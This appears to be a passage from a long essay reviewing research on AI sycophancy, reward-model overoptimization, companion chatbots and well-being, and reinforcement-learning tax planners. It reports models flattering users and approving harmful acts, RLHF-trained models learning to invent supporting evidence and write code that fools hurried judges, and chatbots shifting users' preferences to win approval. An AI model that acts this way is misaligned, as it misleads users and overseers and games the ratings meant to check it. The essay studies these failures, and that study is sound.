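The update was an extreme case of a common fault. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. On 3,027 requests for advice, people approved in 39% of their replies, and the models' approval rate was 48% higher on average. Another 2,000 cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. All were chosen because the writer had lost the vote, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of them. The models also approved of 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

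The paper summarizes these results by saying that AI affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This appears to mean percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by construction, so a relative increase can't be calculated. For the advice requests and harmful actions, the rates also leave out replies that took no clear side. The median model took a side on only 885 of the 3,027 advice requests, though other ways of counting gave the same pattern. The 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues dates the tests to March–August 2025. They tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was released months before the April update.

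Three experiments then tested how flattery affects people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit quarrels and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they described a real quarrel of their own over eight rounds to GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite. Participants then rated how right they had been and whether they should apologize, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves.

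| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, with flattery | Willingness to repair, with flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In two of the experiments, they were 13% more willing to use the same source again. Many described the flattering model as objective or fair. When participants wrote a letter to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of those who had read flattery apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Labelling a reply as AI-written made people trust it less but had no significant effect on its influence.

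These experiments all compared approval with disapproval, without a neutral reply or a group that received no advice. In the live chat, the disapproving model condemned whatever the participant had done, and nobody knew who had been at fault. Being less willing to apologize is bad for someone who owes an apology but may be good for someone who doesn't. The experiments therefore provide much stronger evidence that flattery influences people than that it made these participants worse off.

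In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants each make 10 of 30 possible decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. One group then decided without AI, while the rest talked to a chatbot before deciding. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet it moved people away from their first leanings, narrowing the gap between those who leaned opposite ways by 0.22 standard deviations. It also improved accuracy on tasks with a right answer.

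A chatbot prompted to flatter even more was 59 points more likely to raise a supporting argument. People who used it stayed about as far apart as people who had no chatbot, so the extra flattery seems to have cancelled the benefit of the advice without pushing them to extremes. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that AI would push people further in the direction they already leaned.

Participants also found the extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This is compatible with the quarrel experiments, where participants rated flattery higher than condemnation. People may like some approval and still dislike gushing, as the complaints about GPT-4o suggest. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy in newer ones. The decisions in their study were mostly economic, though, and advice may work differently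 in a family quarrel.

### Over-optimizing a learned score

User ratings are informative, and OpenAI noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Problems arise when a system searches hard for replies that score well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true ones. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between replies, then optimized a language model against these smaller models.

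The simplest method the researchers used is *best-of-n sampling*. The language model writes n replies to the same prompt, the small reward model scores them all, and the researchers keep the highest-scoring one. A larger n selects more strongly for a high score.

To measure how far this moves the replies from the starting model, they used the *KL divergence*. For each reply, one takes the logarithm of how many times more likely the new process is to produce it than the starting model, and then averages over the new process's replies. For best-of-n sampling, this comes to log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0 for n = 1, about 1.4 for n = 10 and about 5.9 for n = 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score follows

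R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how fast the small reward model's errors reduce the gain. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.1, R is 1.6 at d = 2, peaks at 2.5 at d = 5, and returns to zero at d = 10, where the chosen reply is no better on average than the first one the model would have written. In the actual experiments, the small reward model's score kept rising while the true score fell.

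These invented values make the arithmetic easy but exaggerate the distances, since reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion replies to each prompt. Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000 replies, which corresponds to a d of about 3.2. For reinforcement learning, they found a similar formula with log d in place of the d inside the brackets. In their experiments, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model was no better than stopping training early.

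Random error in the scores can't by itself explain the fall in quality. Suppose each score is the reply's true quality plus an unrelated random error, and both follow bell curves of equal width. A reply that scores 4 points above average is then about 2 points better than average, and the other 2 points are error. Choosing higher-scoring replies still improves quality, but only by about half the increase in score. Quality can fall only if the errors are worse among the highest-scoring replies. For example, a reward model may learn that warm replies are good, because they were better in its training comparisons, and then be used to score replies far warmer than any of those.

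A reward model may be right about nearly all ordinary replies and wrong about the few that an optimizer finds. This is a problem for the second step of the argument for optimism, in which an evaluator who is competent with a criterion judges new artifacts reliably. The optimization itself causes the distribution shift and pushes outputs towards the evaluator's mistakes. Searching harder for factors of 8,051 does not have this effect, because the multiplication checker makes no mistakes that a search could find. A loose test suite does make such mistakes, as the AI-written programs showed.

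*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. It also shows that correcting for reply length does not solve the problem and may make it worse.

More preference data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive that the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Once data is the limit, doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M. Ignoring constants, that means going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000⁴, or a trillion. Their experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons fit this formula very well, though log M without the square root fits nearly as well. The true scores in these experiments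 again came from a reward model, and the paper leaves tests with human preferences to future work. The practical advice is to let K grow only about as fast as log M. The paper also cites work in which combining several reward models, or assuming the worst where a score is uncertain, reduced over-optimization.

### Approval without correctness

Training can teach a model to mislead people as well as reward models. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers then gave 35 people up to three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students up to ten minutes to judge each program. The judges earned more when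 they were right.

The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model based on careful judgements of such arguments and once with one based on general user preferences. Approval of its answers rose by 6.0 percentage points with the first reward model and 9.4 with the second, while approval of programs rose by 14.3 points. Correctness barely improved in any of these cases.

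The judges also became worse at spotting mistakes. After the question-answering model was trained on the careful judgements, they accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0%. Their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The question-answering model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the few simple tests judges typically tried, which is roughly what its training had rewarded.

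The models had about seven billion parameters and were far weaker than today's, and the judges were short of time. But the researchers used a fairly standard form of RLHF and had not tried to produce misleading answers. A technique that detects deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly did no better than chance on these unplanned ones. The researchers could detect the problem because both tasks had an answer key. Nobody has an answer key for whether a user should forgive a friend, so the same training could raise approval there without improving the advice, and there would be no sign of the failure.

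### Better raters, written principles and longer-term signals

Optimists can reply that these failures come from poor signals, which developers can replace with more careful raters, written principles and evidence collected over a longer period. Each of these fixes has some support.

Better ratings help, as Gao and colleagues found when they trained reward models on more data. But careful raters are not enough. Wen and colleagues' first reward model learned from people who had no time limit, yet training on it made wrong answers more convincing, by about the same amount as training on general preferences did.

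Ratings may also be only part of the cause. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three families of small open models. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. OLMo 3 went from agreeing with 81.8% of users' opinions to 93.5% in a later stage that used RLVR, so a mechanically checkable reward does not necessarily prevent flattery. These findings do not refute OpenAI's explanation of the April update, which involved live ratings from ChatGPT's users, but they suggest that developers also have to look at the example answers a model learns from before anyone rates it.

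Written principles have more support, provided someone tests whether the model follows them. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but the company's release process included no test for it. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in conversations with a simulated user who sends five messages and pushes back. Without special instructions, Grok 4.6 was sycophantic in 26.2% of conversations and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4%, and about a third of the failures were severe.

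The researchers then gave the models sets of written instructions, including one to put accuracy first and another to combine accuracy with warmth in proportion to what the user had shared. They also measured coldness, such as correcting an upset user without acknowledging their distress.

| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold |
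|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the basic ones | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | at most 0.9% |

A few paragraphs of instructions therefore made a very large difference. Testing only for sycophancy would have favored the accuracy-first version without revealing how often it ignored people's feelings. Choosing between the last two rows means judging how much flattery to accept to avoid coldness, and people may reasonably want a different balance when grieving than when checking a contract.

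These percentages do not estimate how often the models flatter people in everyday use. The researchers built two versions of each scenario and preferred one that another model had failed, and they wrote the instructions for accuracy and warmth with their own scoring rules in view. But 94% of the failures they identified came after the model's first reply, so a single-question test would miss most of them. *SyPS* (2026) also warns that neutrally worded tests may understate the problem, because real users often sound confident or distressed.

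Pulipaka and colleagues say no way to fix the problem during training has been established yet. They also advise against using their automatic judge as a reward, since a model would then learn to follow the rules as the judge applies them.

Longer-term signals have the least evidence behind them. OpenAI said that it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily, but neither of its explanations includes results. Researchers have begun to study people over months of chatbot use. Measuring satisfaction later would catch some bad advice, such as encouragement to quit a job when the user regrets quitting within a month. But it still relies on the user's own rating, and a man whose chatbot assured him that he was right about his brother may be just as satisfied a year later, even if the brothers have stopped speaking.

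## Companion chatbots and what counts as well-being

Companion chatbots act as a friend, partner or confidant. Users' ratings of them are as hard to interpret as ratings of advice, so researchers have measured users' loneliness, mood and contact with other people over weeks or months. Trials can compare these outcomes with how users would have fared without the companion, but concluding that it is good for them also requires a view of what makes a life go well, which trials cannot supply.

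### The OpenAI and MIT trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week randomized trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The trial had nine groups, one for each combination of three kinds of chatbot and three kinds of conversation (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The chatbot used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. Participants picked their own topics, received a new personal prompt every day (such as what they were most grateful for) or received a new impersonal prompt every day (such as how historical events shaped technology).

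| Outcome | Scale | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | Feels isolated, however much company the person has |
| Socialization | 0–5 | Has more contact with family and friends |
| Emotional dependence | 1–5 | Feels a need for the chatbot and distress without it |
| Problematic use | 1–5 | Uses it excessively or compulsively, with bad consequences |

None of these main outcomes is happiness or satisfaction with life.

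After four weeks, participants were on average slightly less lonely but socialized slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show that ChatGPT caused either change, and Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes. Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Those who used it for longer each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it than others who had started at the same level. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month might well talk to a chatbot more and also feel lonelier.

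The comparisons between kinds of chatbot are stronger because the researchers assigned people to them at random. For the same amount of daily use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people with text, though this advantage faded among heavy users. However, people given the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those given text, so a comparison at equal use leaves out any harm the engaging voice did by keeping people talking longer.

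In the trial, personal prompts left people slightly lonelier than free choice of topic did, but also less dependent on the chatbot. Personal conversation therefore looks worse for people on the loneliness scale and better on the dependence scale, and the data can't show which scale matters more.

### Trials of loneliness and attachment

Some studies have found that companion chatbots relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) proposes that this depends mainly on users feeling heard, and less on how well the chatbot converses. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which summarizes this research, reports experimental support for that explanation. A companion eased loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task assistant, and about as much as a human stranger did. The relief was temporary, though researchers also found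 it in week-long tests.

A two-week comparison with human company was less favourable to chatbots. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment in which 296 first-semester university students each day either texted a fellow student they didn't know, chatted with a supportive bot called Sam, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Chatting with Sam did no more for loneliness than journaling, although it left students in a less negative mood.

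Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that people need to give care as well as receive it. The comparison was a little uneven because, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, the students paired with a person had briefly met their partners beforehand. Students also have plenty of chances to meet people, and Li's colleague Elizabeth Dunn thinks a companion chatbot could benefit isolated elderly users more.

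Chatbots that coach people may work better than ones that only keep them company. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomized trial of Flourish, an app whose AI coach leads students from conversation into short well-being exercises. A six-week study of a wellness companion, apparently Flourish, found better emotional and general well-being among students who had the app than among those who didn't, possibly because of the exercises.

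In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how a chatbot's friendliness affects people. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of Llama 3.1, an open model, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A third of them had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general assistants such as ChatGPT. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity by an amount λ. At λ = −1 the model was cold and formal, and at λ = +1 it joked, displayed emotion and claimed to have had experiences of its own. Another 1,506 people had one conversation each.

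On a 100-point scale, participants rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet people with friendly versions scored 6 points higher on both sadness when conversations ended and interest in finding AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a gap between *liking* an experience and *wanting* more of it. After a month, they found no detectable difference between people with friendly and cold versions in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection).

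The study classifies 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their wanting rose while their liking fell. This is less alarming than it sounds, since wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%, so about 28% would show both changes if the two were unrelated. The comparison between versions is more informative. One extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a friendly version rather than a cold one. Both appeal and attachment were greatest at about λ = 0.5, and the median model released in 2025 was already at about 0.28. Developers who train on approval after a single conversation will overestimate how much people keep liking a friendly chatbot.

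### Surveys over a longer period

Surveys can follow people for longer, but participants choose for themselves whether to use a chatbot. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used it most intensively tended to keep doing so. At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being.

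These links were weak. Chatbot use that was one standard deviation more intense was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less in-person contact, and each standard deviation of in-person contact was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. More intense use was therefore linked, through reduced contact, to well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower (0.17 × 0.14). All three measurements came from the second survey, so unhappiness could have led people to avoid their friends and turn to a chatbot. The averages may still hide a group that fares worse. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who went to companions for emotional support.

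*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year, and its results depended on the measure. When the researchers used a single question about emotional isolation, an increase in chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected. The researchers call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

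Gallup surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries in 2026. Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and that they felt lonely more often than the others. Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* reports that their odds of being very lonely were about 70% higher after allowing for other factors. If 25% of non-users were very lonely, about 36% of otherwise similar users would be. Gallup could not tell whether loneliness leads to companion use or the reverse, and it did not sample at random in 14 of the countries.

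### Three theories applied to one user

Suppose better trials settled all of these questions about cause and effect. Daniel, an invented user, is 45, lives alone, and has talked to a companion chatbot every evening for two years. He enjoys it and wants to continue. He has stopped seeing his old friends and doesn't miss them. Everyone agrees that without the chatbot he would still see them on Fridays but would be somewhat less cheerful over the week as a whole. Is the chatbot good for him?

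The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines well-being as what is ultimately good for a person, unlike money, which is good only for what it brings. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) follows the philosopher Derek Parfit in dividing theories of well-being into three families.

*Hedonists* believe that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Daniel has more pleasure with the chatbot than he would without it, so a hedonist will say it is good for him, whether or not anyone on the other side of the conversation cares about him. In the best-known objection, Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in for life, which suggests that they value more than how life feels.

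*Desire theorists* believe that a life goes well to the extent that people actually get what they want, whether or not they feel satisfied. A woman who wants a faithful husband does not have what she wants if he is deceiving her, even if she never finds out. Daniel wants the chatbot's company and has it, so a simple desire theory favours the chatbot. But he may also want somebody to care about him. If the chatbot can't, this desire is unfulfilled even though he feels cared for. Other desire theorists count only what Daniel would want if he were fully informed, and it is hard to know what that would be.

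*Objective-list theorists* believe that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Their lists usually include friendship, knowledge and achievement. On this view, losing his friends is bad for Daniel even though he doesn't miss them. Most lists also include pleasure, so whether the chatbot has made his life worse overall depends on how much weight the theorist gives friendship. Critics find it presumptuous to tell a contented man that his life is going badly, and supporters of such lists disagree about what should be on them.

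A hedonist and an objective-list theorist could agree about every hour of Daniel's week and still disagree about whether the chatbot is good for him. A larger trial would not settle this. With the heart drugs, everyone accepted survival as the standard and only had to wait for data on deaths. Hedonists and desire theorists can also disagree when someone is getting something they increasingly want but enjoy less, as some of Kirk and colleagues' participants were.

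### Thick concepts and mixed claims

Measuring something more ordinary, such as dependence, may not let researchers avoid these disputes, because many ordinary words also express judgements. The philosopher Bernard Williams used the term *thick concepts* for ideas such as cruelty, courage and treachery, which describe and evaluate at the same time. Calling a remark cruel both describes and condemns it. *Good* and *right* are thin by comparison, because they evaluate an act but barely describe it.

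Emotional dependence is thick in this sense. A person with diabetes needs insulin every day and would be very distressed to lose it, but nobody considers this an unhealthy attachment. Williams thought people could not reliably apply a thick concept to new cases unless they at least understood its evaluative point from the inside. Some philosophers reply that one can separate the description from the evaluation. A program could then measure things such as hours of use and distress at separation, and people could judge whether they are bad. This is easy for hours of use but much harder for "excessive" use, since what counts as excessive depends on what else the person should be doing.

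In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, the Cambridge philosopher Anna Alexandrova uses the term *mixed claim* for an empirical generalization about something whose definition relies on a standard of what is good. "Companion use lowers well-being" is a mixed claim, while "Companion users spend less time with other people" is an ordinary empirical one. LSE's *Value-Added Science* contrasts mixed claims, in which values are part of what the claim means, with more familiar ways values enter science, such as influencing which topics scientists choose or how much evidence they demand.

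In *Living with AI Companions*, for example, Zhang and colleagues measured well-being with the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving, which covers social as well as psychological well-being. A user who withdraws from friends may score lower partly because the inventory counts social well-being. A hedonist could accept Daniel's score as accurate but deny that it measures how well his life is going.

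Alexandrova wants scientists to keep making mixed claims but to be accountable for the judgements in them. In The Brains Blog's *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, she argues that to be legitimate, the science must make its value judgements openly, include the people concerned and pay attention to conflicts between values, but need not find the true theory of well-being. She also thinks a definition should suit its project, and Daily Nous' *Philosophy of Well-Being* quotes her as asking for one that is "epistemically accessible, reasonably simple". A definition that works well in a study of lonely teenagers might therefore work poorly in a study of widowers.

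For companion chatbots, this would presumably mean that researchers publish every question on a scale and explain why time with other people counts toward well-being. They would consult current users, former users and their families before choosing the scale. They would also report, as the year-long study of loneliness did, whether the result changes under a different measure.

Scientists could avoid mixed claims by reporting only that companion use lowers scores on a particular inventory, and leave readers to decide whether the inventory measures well-being. This is more cautious, but it does little to help a parent who wants to know whether an app is harmful, and somebody still has to choose which scores to collect. *Reformed division of labor for the science of wellbeing* describes one camp that wants to base measures on philosophers' theories and another that prefers to start from direct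 measures of well-being. Alexandrova pursues both approaches at once. But even a measure described as direct depends on a judgement about what counts as well-being. For example, a life-satisfaction question favours Daniel's chatbot because the answer depends only on his own view.

I think the more serious difficulty is that an open and inclusive process can still reach the wrong answer. Contented users may greatly outnumber the friends they have dropped, and whoever organizes the consultation must decide whether those friends count as people concerned. Alexandrova's proposal lets people see who made the judgement and argue with them, which is useful, but it gives far less assurance than a sound checker does.

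### When the chatbot changes the person judging it

Consulting users is also difficult because a companion may have changed what they want. People sometimes adjust their wishes to what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster explained such *adaptive preferences* with the fable of the fox that can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. A man who has given up hope of friendship may likewise stop wanting it, so his contentment is weak evidence that he has lost nothing.

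Talking to a chatbot can change the people who are judging it. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, a month of daily talk with a friendly version made people more interested in AI companionship, while a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. The daily talk also strengthened their belief that AI systems are conscious, by about 5 points out of 100. They therefore judged the chatbot at the end with different wishes and beliefs from those they had when they first tried it.

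*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem mathematically. In the usual model of reinforcement learning, an action a takes the world from state s to state s′, and a fixed function R(s, a, s′) gives the reward. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same person may score the same event differently at different times. The AI's actions can also change θ.

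Suppose that each week, Daniel's chatbot either keeps him talking every evening or stays in the background. At first he values his friends and dislikes the constant talk. After one week of it, he prefers the chatbot, and he stays that way as long as the talk continues. If the chatbot then stayed in the background for a week, he would return to his original preferences.

| Who judges | A week of constant talk | A week in the background |
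|---|---|---|
| Daniel before | −4 | +2 |
| Daniel after | +5 | −1 |

Over ten weeks, Daniel's earlier self scores constant talk at −40 and the background at +20, while his later self scores them at +50 and −10. No plan is best for both. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this *normatively ambiguous*.

A developer could score each week by what Daniel thinks at the time. Constant talk then gets −4 for the first week and +5 for each of the other nine, a total of 41, while the background gets only 20. Over H weeks, constant talk wins if

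−4 + 5(H − 1) > 2H

which is true when H is greater than 3. Training for satisfaction over ten weeks would therefore favour changing Daniel, and training for satisfaction over two weeks would not. Shorter periods are not always safer, however. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which pleases people at once and costs their trust later.

Asking Daniel at the end for a verdict on the whole period has the same flaw. The new Daniel rates a period of constant talk +50, while the old Daniel rates ten weeks with the chatbot in the background only +20. Carroll and colleagues think the standard form of RLHF resembles this objective, because people judge an answer after it may already have persuaded them.

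One could instead rely on what Daniel wanted at the start, which gives the right result here if his friends matter. But people's first preferences may be mistaken, and a system that served only those could stop them from changing their minds. It could also make them miserable, as in a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, so his AI assistant encourages him, but once he becomes a poet he hates it.

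They compare eight objectives of this kind and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of their own proposals accepts a plan only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as having the AI do nothing. If staying in the background counts as doing nothing, this rule forbids even one week of constant talk, because each such week takes 6 points off the total that the earlier Daniel would give.

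The rule can also forbid good influence. Suppose the same numbers apply to a shy man whose chatbot urges him to join a choir. He hates the idea, goes along anyway, and is soon glad he did. Most people would trust the man's later judgment here and the earlier one in Daniel's case, although the two tables are identical. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by telling different stories about the same mathematics. The relevant difference is probably whether the chatbot gave the man good reasons or exploited a weakness, but *exploited* is another thick concept.

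### What people already agree on

Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without any theory of changing preferences. Competing theories of well-being also agree on a great deal. Severe depression is painful, prevents people from getting most of what they want, and makes friendship and achievement harder, so hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists all regard it as bad. Families have sued companion companies over the deaths of young users. A court hearing such a case has to decide what the chatbot caused, but it doesn't need a theory of well-being to decide whether the death was a harm.

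A supporter of any of the three theories could recommend texting a fellow student, since the students who did so became less lonely, had contact with a real person, and were the most likely to carry on after the experiment ended. The pattern among heavy users in the OpenAI and MIT trial would be bad on almost any view of well-being if the chatbot caused it, so better evidence about cause would be more useful there than a better theory.

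An evaluator could adapt Carroll and colleagues' cautious rule to theories of well-being, giving a verdict on a companion chatbot when all the plausible theories agree and otherwise reporting what they disagree about. This would settle many of the cases that matter most, including chatbots that encourage self-harm or keep children awake all night, but it would not settle Daniel's case.

Cases like Daniel's may become more common. The theories often agree because the things they value usually occur together. In Gallup's survey, the share of young people who were very lonely fell from 32% to 21% as the quality of their in-person friendships rose. But a companion chatbot can provide enjoyment without friendship, and training it on users' enjoyment would favour whatever they enjoy most. Daniel would rate such a chatbot highly and renew his subscription, so the company would have no reason to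 suspect a problem.

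## Tax and sharing rules scored by a social welfare formula

Almost any change in taxes makes some people better off and others worse off. Even if every theory of well-being agreed on how each person would fare, a government would still have to weigh some people's gains against others' losses. Economists express this weighing as a *social welfare function*, a formula that takes a number for each person, such as income or well-being, and returns one score for the group. The criterion is mechanically checkable because a computer can calculate the score exactly. It is also value-laden because choosing a formula requires a value judgement, as *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) notes in its summary of the theory.

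### Three formulas for two people

Suppose a society consists of Maria and Tom, and its government can choose between three policies. The table shows their yearly incomes under each policy, in thousands of dollars, and the policy's score under each formula, with the highest score for each formula in bold.

| Policy | Maria | Tom | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 80 | **100** | 1,600 | 20 |
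| B | 40 | 50 | 90 | **2,000** | 40 |
| C | 42 | 45 | 87 | 1,890 | **42** |

The sum of incomes is the *utilitarian* formula if an extra dollar does everyone equal good. Utilitarians want the largest total well-being, whoever has it, but most of them think a dollar does more good for a poor person. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, adding up well-being ranks the policies the same way as multiplying incomes, because log a + log b = log(ab). A utilitarian who believes this will choose B. Supporters of A and B therefore disagree partly about a factual question, which is how much good an extra dollar does at different incomes.

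The product is called *Nash welfare*, after the mathematician John Nash, who used it in a theory of bargaining. It weights equal percentage changes equally, which makes it a compromise between a large total and an equal division. Moving from C to B lowers Maria's income by about 5% and raises Tom's by 11%, so the product goes up.

The minimum is associated with the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Rawls argued that they would protect whoever ends up worst off, which here means choosing C. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to defend the utilitarian formula. He argued that people behind the veil should assume they are equally likely to be anyone, a disagreement with Rawls that better income data would not settle.

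*From Gravity to Confinement* (2026) uses equations from physics to design redistribution but leaves the choice of a target to political philosophy. It finds that a utilitarian planner typically redistributes less than a Rawlsian one, because the utilitarian gives some weight to the gains of the wealthy.

### The AI Economist

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to search for tax rates that maximize such a score. Their simulated economy has four or ten workers on a grid. They gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses that pay between 10 and 30 coins each, depending on the builder's skill. Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, a planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end of the year the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares.

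The workers and the planner are both neural networks. The workers learn to maximize their own utility, which rises with income and falls with labour, and the planner learns to maximize the social score. Training them is hard because each side's best behaviour depends on the other's. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes for 50 million steps, then trained the workers and planner together for another billion steps, starting with low and fairly random taxes.

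The researchers compared the result with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates tax rates from the distribution of incomes and their *elasticity*, or how much people's earnings respond to tax rates. In a simple economy that meets the formula's assumptions, the planner found practically the same rates as the formula. In the larger simulation, the planner's rates scored 12% higher than the formula's on equality times productivity with four workers, and 8.6% higher with ten. On a second score, the gains were 8% and 2%. For a fair comparison, the researchers used whichever elasticity gave Saez's formula its best result.

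The choice of score can change which of two ordinary tax schedules ranks higher. The Saez rates always did better than a version of the US federal rates on the second score, but often did worse on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers.

"Equality times productivity" sounds like an even-handed compromise. Productivity is the sum of all incomes. Equality is 1 when everyone has the same and 0 when one person has everything, and Zheng and colleagues calculate it from the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality:

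equality = 1 − [N/(N − 1)] × Gini

For two people, multiplying this by productivity gives exactly twice the lower income. Policies A, B and C score 40, 80 and 84, so the formula ranks them as Rawls's would. For N people, if x₁ is the lowest income and x_N the highest, some algebra turns the score into

Σ [2(N − k)/(N − 1)] × x_k, adding over k from 1 to N

With four people, the weights from poorest to richest are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0. Because the richest person's income has no weight, incomes of 10, 10, 10 and 100 score 40, the same as incomes of 10, 10, 10 and 10. The top earner still affects the score indirectly, by paying taxes and buying materials from the others, but any gain the top earner keeps adds nothing. Few people would guess this from the formula's name, though some would defend it.

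The second score, which Zheng and colleagues call utilitarian, weights each worker's utility by the inverse of income, so a worker with 10 coins counts four times as much as one with 40. An ordinary utilitarian would count them equally.

The simulated workers adapted in ways the Saez formula does not account for. They shifted income between years to pay less tax, and when the rate in a high bracket rose, the top earner bought fewer materials, so the poorest workers earned less. With four workers, the planner's best schedule taxed incomes between 39 and 160 coins most heavily and the brackets on either side lightly. The researchers could not give an intuitive explanation of schedules like this.

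Zheng and colleagues say that the results are not ready to be used as policy. The simulation has at most ten workers, all rational, and no children, illness or retirement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of tax schedules depends on the welfare function and on the assumption that people respond only in ways the simulation includes. A real builder facing a high tax might emigrate or take payment in cash.

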